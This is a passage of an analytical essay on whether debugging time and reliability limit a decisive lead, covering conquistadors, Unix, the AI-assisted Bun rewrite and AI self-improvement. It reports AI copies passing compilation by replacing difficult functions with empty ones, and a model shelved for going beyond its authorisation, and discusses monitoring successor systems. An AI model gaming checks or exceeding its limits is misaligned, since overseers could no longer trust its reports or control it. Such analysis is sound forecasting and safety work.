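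In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process. A small force wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards at the final assault on Tenochtitlán, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. A force of 500 needs to double only eight times to reach 128,000. At each stage, the force has to beat or persuade only the next opponent, so its advantage can be modest.

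None of the three had to debug a new technology. Steel swords, horses, cannon and ocean-going ships had been in use for generations, and the men knew how to handle them. Their fielding time was close to zero, while the Aztecs and Incas were centuries away from making steel. The cases show how much a small lead in force can achieve when the technology is mature and the opponent is divided. They offer little support for the idea that a group could do the same with a machine it had just invented.

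Disease is the most common objection. One reader of the essay cited Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond on the effects of European diseases in the Americas, and argued that smallpox mattered far more than weapons or strategy. It killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro came, and his death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It also struck Tenochtitlán before the final assault. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and the reader attributed the delay to Africans' immunity to the same diseases.

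Kokotajlo at first said his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. His best counterexample to it is Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him. But Afonso took ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden, which would have let him close the Red Sea to his rivals.

Others question how much of the conquering the Spanish did. Readers of the talk cited *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* by the historian Matthew Restall, who emphasises that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and sought allies for their own wars. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied much of Cortés's army, had been fighting the Aztecs long before he landed. The Spanish also left most local rulers in place at first and collected tribute through them. Much of the evidence comes from the conquerors, and Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate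 history paper, that they wrote to present the conquest as a just war.

Kokotajlo found Afonso by looking for a third successful conqueror, so his cases have the same bias as a list of famous jumps. When asked about failures, he guessed that up to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, later landed in Florida with about 300 men, four of whom survived. Pizarro's success was also slower than the ambush suggests. The Incas wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements during one revolt, and Spain did not conquer their last independent state until 1572, forty years after he arrived.

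## How far the argument holds for software

The United States needed years to produce an arsenal of atomic bombs, but software needs no factories. Once a program works on one computer, its makers can copy it to a million others at almost no cost, so fielding it takes little more than debugging it and getting people to use it.

### What cheap copies change

Cheap copies also speed up debugging, because thousands can run at once and split testing that would take one machine decades. Each trial takes less time to prepare, too, since a programmer can change a line and rerun the program in minutes, while a new chip takes months to make. If the program fails, the programmer can often repeat the run exactly and watch where it goes wrong.

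Software repairs are as easy to distribute as the software itself. The German army had to send its first Panther tanks back for rebuilding, but a software company can send a repair to all its customers at once over the internet. A faulty update can spread just as fast. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike issued an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the computers could not start properly, and someone had to repair each of them by hand.

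### What stays difficult

CrowdStrike's fault occurred because one part of its software expected 21 pieces of data and another supplied only 20. The company's tests missed this partly because they accepted any value for the 21st. Faults like this depend on how parts combine, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. Even a function that only adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. A million computers, each trying a billion inputs a second, would need about 10 million billion years to try them all.

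Programmers can sometimes prove that a program is correct instead of testing it, which replaces trials with design. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools for it. The proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, but the specification may still not describe what people need.

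A program that works reliably in one setting can also fail in a new one. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from the slower Ariane 4, could not store a number as large as the new rocket's horizontal speed. The backup computer ran the same software and failed the same way.

Most programs depend on other people's programs as well. In 2016 a programmer removed 11 lines of his code from a public library, and thousands of projects that relied on them could not be built. A fix also helps only those who install it. Microsoft fixed a serious weakness in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used that weakness to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix.

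### Multics and Unix

The best-known case of a cruder program beating a more ambitious one is Unix, an operating system that two disappointed contributors to Multics began in 1969. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs had started Multics about five years earlier. They wanted a computer that would serve a community of users at once, day and night, like an electricity supply. They also wanted strong security and the ability to replace parts while the computer ran. The contractor for the main programming language failed to deliver, so the team wrote its own version. Bell Labs gave up on the project in April 1969, and MIT opened Multics to its users that October.

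Ken Thompson, who had worked on Multics at Bell Labs, wrote the first version of Unix in about three weeks on a small computer that hardly anyone was using. Tom Van Vleck, a Multics programmer, recalls telling Thompson's colleague Dennis Ritchie that half of his own code was for recovering from errors. Ritchie replied that they had left all that out of Unix. If something went wrong, the system crashed, and someone shouted down the hall to restart it.

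Unix spread to thousands of sites, while Multics reached about 80. But Multics worked, and some of its customers kept it until 2000. Its late start hurt it less than its need for large, expensive computers. Unix also benefited from an antitrust settlement that kept Bell's parent company, AT&T, out of the computer business. As a result, AT&T licensed Unix to universities cheaply and gave them the source code, and their students found and fixed many of Unix's faults.

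Unix was also less of a fresh start than it might seem from the three weeks. Thompson and Ritchie took several ideas from Multics, including nested folders, and they knew from experience which parts of Multics had caused trouble. As followers, they got much of the benefit of the leader's trials without having to repeat them.

### Lisp machines and "worse is better"

Lisp machines lost to Unix workstations in the 1980s largely because of price, and debugging had little to do with it. They were computers built to run Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers. A programmer could inspect and change almost any part of the system while it was running, and many users thought the machines far better than Unix workstations, but a single one could cost as much as a house. Makers of ordinary workstations sold many more machines, so they could spend more on each new generation of chips, and by the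 late 1980s their computers ran Lisp well enough at a fraction of the price. On a typical experience curve, a company that has made 100 times as many machines as its rival spends less than a quarter as much to make each one.

Richard Gabriel, whose company sold Lisp for ordinary workstations, offered a more general explanation in his 1991 essay *Lisp: Good News, Bad News, How to Win Big*. He wrote that designers at MIT wanted "the right thing", which had to be correct, consistent and simple to use, even if that made it hard to build. Designers at Bell Labs cared most that a program was simple to build, an approach he called "worse is better".

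Gabriel's example is a program that has asked the operating system for something slow, like reading a file, when an interruption arrives. MIT's system backed out of the request and restarted it afterwards, so the program didn't have to handle the interruption. This was difficult to get right. Unix reported an error, and every programmer had to remember to check for it and try again. Gabriel argued that the simpler system would run on more kinds of computer and so spread first. He expected its users to get used to its faults, then improve it until it was almost the right thing. He advised releasing half of the right thing early and bringing it up to 90% once it had spread.

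Gabriel's argument is close to Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but Gabriel adds that the worse version's users provide the trials that improve it. He was never sure he believed his own argument. He wrote a rebuttal under the name Nickieben Bourbaki, arguing that nobody should deliberately aim below the best, even if they have to compromise later. He also wrote two papers for a conference panel in 2000, one on each side.

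His doubts seem justified, because many crude programs never spread, and price explains much of what happened to both Multics and Lisp machines. "Worse" is also a confusing word for Unix, which was the better design in one respect. Because it left things out, it had fewer parts and therefore fewer places where faults could go unnoticed.

### A port in eleven days

Thompson wrote a small program in three weeks, and in May 2026 AI systems rewrote a large one, Bun, in less time. Developers use Bun to run software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to move 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it.

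He wanted to change languages because Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes before anyone runs the code, so the port was an attempt to replace trials with better design.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the AI, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He set up about 50 automated workflows and supervised them himself. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a change, and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

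According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but nothing worked yet, and most of the other nine days were spent debugging. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Once the tests could run, two days of repairs cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. The copies of Claude undid one another's work until Sumner restricted the commands they could use, and some copies got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. The tests filled the computer's disk and crashed it several times. On 14 May every test passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

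The whole job cost about $165,000 in AI use at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

The port relied heavily on existing work. The old program determined what every line of the new one should do. The tests were in a third language, so they could check either version, and on Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Bun's developers had put much of what they learned from five years of failures into those tests. The port could therefore skip most of the trial and error that had produced the design.

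The software entrepreneur Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this objection undersells the result. In his view, AI can produce a highly complex program whenever people can direct it properly and build a system to verify the program. That may be right, but for a radically new program, building the verification system is a large part of the problem. People can't write a million checks for behaviour they haven't yet decided on. The other rewrites that Anthropic reports, of ten code packages in a month, also started from working programs.

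Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, criticizes the tests. He created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's makers, but he reasonably asks why the tests had missed so many faults in the old version if they were thorough enough to verify a million new lines that no person had fully reviewed. By July the new version had fixed 128 faults present in the last Zig release, which the tests had evidently not caught.

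They also missed some faults that the port introduced. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed, which is very few for a program of this size. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too low for some real projects.

Anthropic put the new version of Bun into its own coding product, Claude Code, 34 days after the tests passed, and hardly anyone noticed. Willison dates the first stable release for everyone else to 20 August, 98 days after the tests passed. That release also contained many new features, so the port can't account for the whole wait. During those months Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of security review and used a program that, by July, had fed unusual input to Bun's code 100 billion times, which led to about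 15 repairs.

The port matters to a contest between rivals mainly as evidence of how easily they can copy each other's software. Bun's code and tests are public, so any group with a similar model and enough money could have made the same port. If AI makes it much cheaper to reproduce a debugged program than to develop one, it shortens the lead of whoever did the debugging, unless they keep their code and tests secret.

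### From code to working software

The gains from AI have been smaller in most programming, where there is no finished original to copy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier, then compared how much each produced at successive stages of the work, such as commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (requests for other people to review changes and add them to the project).

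| What developers produced | Multiple of the level expected without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but the two figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the study calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still much more than releases.

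Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort at the next, so extra code does little to make up for missing human effort. Suppose one stage turns code *C* and human effort *H* into finished work, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. Its output is then (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, unless people also do more or AI takes over their part.

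Review is the human part that has come under the most strain. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. Ten months later, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, was a factor of 1.46.

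The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. Open-source projects may be even less careful. *On Autopilot? (2026)* found that 79% of accepted pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

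Quality at the company did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers accepted fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. But people undo a change only after they notice a problem with it, and these figures leave out service failures and code that will be hard to maintain later. They are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

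The gains also depended on the code's age. Using AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. Older code usually has more connections between its parts, so the difference fits McNerney and colleagues' model, though the newer projects also used more modern languages. AI rewrote all of Bun when it was five years old, so thorough tests may matter more than age.

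### Where the limit moves

When code can be written quickly, the slowest part of the work is likely to be deciding what the program should do, checking that it does it, connecting it to other systems or persuading people to use it. Better AI could speed up some of this work. AI reviewers did most of the checking when an Anthropic model ported Bun, and both studies ended before Anthropic released that model.

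Pull request counts don't measure what a team loses by handing over code review. The foundation behind Zig bans AI-written contributions, and Willison quotes its reasoning that review is mainly a way to train new contributors the project can come to trust. A team that stops reading its code may also lose the tacit knowledge it needs when an automated check misses something.

Adoption limits ordinary software companies most. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but use of new apps did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. A group seeking dominance could avoid this problem by using its software itself, though it would then have no customers to find faults.

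It would still have to make the software work against someone else's machines. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 by changing their speed. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had first tested it on centrifuges like Iran's. Its makers needed such centrifuges to learn whether the attack would work, and making more copies of the program would not have provided them. The program later spread far beyond Iran, security researchers analyzed it and published how it worked, and Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges.

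## How far the argument holds for AI systems

An AI model is software, so its owner can copy it for almost nothing, but making a better one still takes a great deal of trial and error. Developers train a model by running a learning procedure on thousands of chips for weeks or months, then test it to find out what it can do. Unlike any earlier technology, AI may come to do this work itself. If it does, debugging might no longer take long enough for rivals to catch up.

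### Normal and abnormal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, because a new capability has no economic effect until people deploy it, and people deploy it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is Epic's software for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

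An argument similar to the one about debugging applies to self-driving cars. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let them operate in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

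In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later talk on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from invention to use into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A large language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. He stresses the gap between the two because tests of a model don't show whether a product will be useful.

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and enormously accelerate progress. They responded to the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, whatever hospitals do. Days before they wrote the response, an untested update had led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept consulting it. In their scenario, only the AI laboratories,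 the government and the military really need to adopt AI quickly.

They also think the two decades of work on self-driving cars show only that machines learn inefficiently from data. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so a machine that learned as efficiently would not need a long loop of trial and error.

An AI system that learned to drive safely with less practice would still have to drive just as many miles to show that it was safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take hundreds of millions of miles, because fatal crashes are so rare. But society licenses teenagers without such proof and accepts that they crash more often than older drivers. A government in a hurry might likewise deploy a new weapon without proof that it was reliable, and accept more failures.

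Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that people can have access to a tool without using it much. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried them on any given day. They also explained why they had written so little about recursive self-improvement, which their critics consider the main issue. They think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better technical design can't remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

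Two months later both sides signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Until then, they expect that automating one part of AI research will leave some other part limiting progress, which will speed up only moderately. They also agreed that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI alone, because they think it requires a long feedback loop with the real world. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, and his two co-authors gave 2033 and 2035.

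*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI isn't continuous with past technologies. That is correct, and the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe matters less in a contest between rivals than they suggest. A group seeking dominance needs to do its own research quickly, keep the results from its rivals and trust the systems it builds, but it doesn't need institutions such as hospitals to change their habits.

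### Why AI research still needs trials

To improve a model, researchers think of a change to the way it learns, train small models with and without the change, and compare them. These experiments use most of a laboratory's computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of models it released and the other 90% on experiments.

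AI systems might soon supply far more researchers than any laboratory employs, but this wouldn't increase the supply of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economic model of this problem. If researchers *L* and computing power *K* both start at 1 and have equal weight, the pace of research is (½*L*ᵖ + ½*K*ᵖ)^(1/p). Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers used the same formula for code and human effort, where p was −3. With a p of −0.2, researchers can make up for scarce chips much more easily, but without more computing power, even an unlimited number of them would make research only (½)^(−5), or 32, times as fast. The table shows how the results vary with p.

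| Value of p | Pace with 10 times the researchers | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Nobody knows how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. One attempt to estimate this, which Cunningham and colleagues review, was inconclusive. A laboratory short of chips could also run smaller experiments or stop hopeless ones early, and a formula based on how laboratories work today would not account for these changes.

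These limits would not necessarily protect rivals. If one company alone worked 5.7 times faster, it would do nearly two years' research in four months, and at 32 times faster it would do more than ten years' research in the same period. A shortage of computing power is therefore more likely to prevent an endless explosion than a decisive head start.

More chips also don't shorten an experiment whose steps have to follow one another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares the problem to raising productivity at a factory that makes robots. The factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers join the team, because people have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI training similarly consists partly of calculations that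 depend on the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one of them sooner.

The researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. This should be easier for AI systems than for people in some respects, since a new copy starts with all the others' knowledge and can read all their results. But the copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

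Whether automated research keeps accelerating then depends on how quickly laboratories get better at dividing up the work. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual prediction of explosive growth still holds. If they improve more slowly, explosive growth comes later, or research settles at a faster but steady pace. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied this, and proposes giving one problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

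*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on the "generation time", the time it takes to complete one round of AI improving AI. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so any number of them can fit within a year. But if every round takes at least a month, at most twelve can fit within a year, however capable the systems become. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not reach infinity in a finite time. A minimum time for training and testing a model therefore limits the speed of AI progress, just as the 14 to 24 weeks needed to make a chip limit the speed of hardware progress, though the minimum for AI may be much shorter.

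Some trials also have to be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in training methods have helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case they describe, a model's capability equals its training computing power multiplied by the smaller of that power and the quality of its algorithms. If computing power is 10, raising the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. In such a world, researchers could not tell from a small experiment whether an idea would work at full scale, and the full-scale test would be the most expensive. They also offer a less restrictive explanation of the evidence, that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year.

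Data might be scarce too, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues. A model can practise programming against automatic tests, but no automatic test can show whether a battle plan or an economic policy would work. Finding out requires feedback from the real world, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to determine the pace of progress.

### How far AI has sped up its own development

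Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up without any additional people or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and the research produces better algorithms. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

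1. **The return to research** measures how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
2. **The effect of algorithms on capability** is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and making algorithms three times as efficient raises it by about seven points.
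3. **The effect of capability on research** is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

The unknown quantity must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point must make research at least about 15% more productive. In other words, the seven points gained by tripling the efficiency of algorithms would have to roughly triple the laboratory's research effort.

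To see whether AI has reached this level, they compare two Anthropic models 16 points apart. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while reaching the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. The real figure is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and human labour is only one of the things research needs.

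This suggests that AI progress has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, but the result is less certain than the two percentages make it look. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Using the highest, tenfold a year instead of threefold, lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7%, which the 9% would pass. Another of their figures could raise the threshold above 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of it achieves less. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because they expect the effect of each point to keep rising.

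They also describe how acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose a model's training has two stages that each account for half the cost, and AI learns to improve only one. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total to 55% of the original, and making it free cuts the total only to 50%. Any further savings must come from the other stage. They call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can easily check its own work.

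Anthropic has published the most direct measurements of how much research AI does. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how people wrote all the company's code in 2021, then used chatbots for short snippets, and later used agents that write whole files. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Despite this rise, its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published the same month, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

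Both results can be true. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, one task after another, the whole job would still take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Even infinitely fast AI would have to do half of such work to double the pace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a growing AI share of research doesn't by itself show sustained improvement. But the share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the limit of 1.35 may not apply for long. At a 90% share, the limit would be a tenfold speed-up.

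AI performance also depends on the kind of work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, in which a program has to run faster or score higher, but they often fail at complex debugging. That is a serious problem for the idea that AI will eliminate the debugging delay, although the finding covers models from the first half of 2026 and could soon be out of date.

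### How long a lead in AI lasts

Leads among published models are short. In a 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead, Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Anthropic's models gained roughly a point a month on the Epoch index between early 2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a seven-week lead amounts to one and a half or two points.

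Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed models. After four months, a rival with enough chips could have a system about as capable as the leader's current one without having trained anything. The rival might still be unable to build the next system, and a model that matches the leader's on standard tests may be worse at unfamiliar work.

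These leads are very short by the standards of this argument. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States, a gap about 30 times as long as seven weeks. How much a seven-week lead matters depends on how long it takes to train a new generation of models. If it takes months, the leader doesn't finish even one more generation before its rival catches up. If it took a week, the leader would finish seven.

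However, an index of published models records when companies release models, which they may already have used privately for months. Suppose one laboratory keeps each model to itself for eight months and another releases its models after two. If they publish equally good models on the same day, the first is six months ahead. Laboratories do use models before releasing them. Sumner used an unreleased model to port Bun, and the model OpenAI shelved in September 2026 exists even if customers can't use it.

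A company could plausibly hide a lead of several months, but a hidden lead of several years would be hard to explain. Hoarding its advances would be expensive, as Christiano objected to Kokotajlo, and the company would also have to stop its staff from leaving with what they knew. In Asterisk, both sides of the debate over whether AI is a normal technology say that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they want governments to watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor signed that statement even though they doubt such improvement will happen.

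Automated research could make secrets easier to keep. Trammell points out that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave to start a competitor, so a laboratory that needed fewer people would leak less of what it knows. Followers also learn by studying the leader's released models, and some train their own systems on those models' answers. They could no longer learn this way from new models if the leader stopped releasing them. The 17 changes of leader happened while laboratories sold almost everything they made, so they may be a poor guide to what would happen if one laboratory stopped selling.

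Theft undermines secrecy because a trained model is a file, and whoever copies it gets the benefit of every experiment that went into it. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American company's model. Kokotajlo's interviewer at 80,000 Hours said this part can seem like a spy film, but found it more convincing if people inside the companies believe that China has already infiltrated them. A thief needs only chips to run a stolen model, so tacit knowledge protects a lead in AI less than it protected the F-22, at least until the thief has to train a successor.

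### Success half the time and success nearly every time

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) puts the same model's horizon at about three hours at an 80% success rate. The model can therefore often complete tasks that would take a person two working days, but it is reliable only on much shorter ones.

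The gap between those two figures gives a rough idea of how much longer high reliability might take. The model's odds of success are even on 16-hour tasks and four to one on three-hour tasks, so halving a task's length multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If this pattern held for shorter tasks, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that time horizons double roughly every four months, and the last column of the table applies that rate to every level of reliability.

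| Success rate | Length of task | Months until this reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 3 hours | 10 |
| 90% | 68 minutes | 15 |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 32 |

The figures for 90% and 99% are extrapolations that assume every horizon grows at the same rate, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Still, if the figures are roughly right, going from a 50% success rate to 80% takes ten months, which is more than twice the open-weight lag and about six times as long as the median leader stays ahead. By the time the leader's system was reliable, anyone would be able to download one that had passed the 50% mark.

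Unreliability matters much less when somebody can check the result. If a model succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time, and an automatic test can pick it out. AI research often provides such tests, because an experiment either improves the model's score or doesn't. A laboratory can therefore make good use of a system that fails half the time, so the argument about unreliable first versions is weakest when AI is used to improve AI. The failures are probably not independent, though, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

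Reliability matters more when a failure can't be undone. The joint statement in Asterisk says it would not be very surprising if AI still couldn't be trusted in 2029 to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time, but wouldn't book London by mistake and then claim to have booked Paris. The statement also says it is possible that AI will still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability, because rare errors take so many different forms. Disarming a nuclear rival demands about as much reliability as any task.

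Unreliability has already delayed a release by a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company held it back after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

This differs from ordinary debugging. The Panther's gears failed to do what the crew wanted, but nobody had to worry that the tank might pursue its own aims. With an AI agent, greater capability can make the fault worse. AI Futures Project's claim that the boldest users set the pace must account for OpenAI, which is a bold user but stopped anyway. Even a two-month delay is longer than the median leader stays ahead.

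But shelving a release keeps a model only from the public. OpenAI could continue using it for research under closer supervision, and a less careful rival might have released it. The fault delays deployment only for developers willing to wait. The leader must therefore choose between letting others catch up and giving important work to a system it knows goes beyond its instructions.

The problem becomes more serious if AI designs its own successors. Anthropic warns that securing and monitoring such systems would matter far more than it does now. People would have to check that each new generation obeys them, and they could not rely on the previous generation alone to do this, because its obedience is also in question. Faster research leaves less time for these checks. A laboratory could skip them to save time, but it might then not control the systems that give it an advantage.

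### What a leader would still need in the physical world

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people at AI companies talk about building superintelligence before China and then beating China, but rarely explain in public what beating China would involve. A program can't occupy a country, so its owner would need weapons, factories or the cooperation of people who have them, or a way to disable a rival's forces through computers alone.

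AI could become extraordinary at software and mathematics before it helps much with engineering that depends on physical trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. A laboratory might then have AI systems that are the world's best programmers and mathematicians, and still have to wait for physical tests, such as those in a wind tunnel.

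*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a Forethought paper, separates improvement in AI software from improvement in chip design and growth in chip production. A software explosion could happen on the chips that one company already has, so it is the type most likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Producing more chips involves many companies in several countries, any of which could bargain for a share or refuse to help. Hanson's objection about self-sufficiency is therefore much weaker against the software explosion than against the industrial growth that would have to follow it.

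Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe AI-driven industrial growth in three stages. They think that in the first stage, AI directing human workers could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories that build robots and more factories could double about once a year. Eventually, molecular-scale machines like those Drexler proposed might copy themselves in days or weeks.

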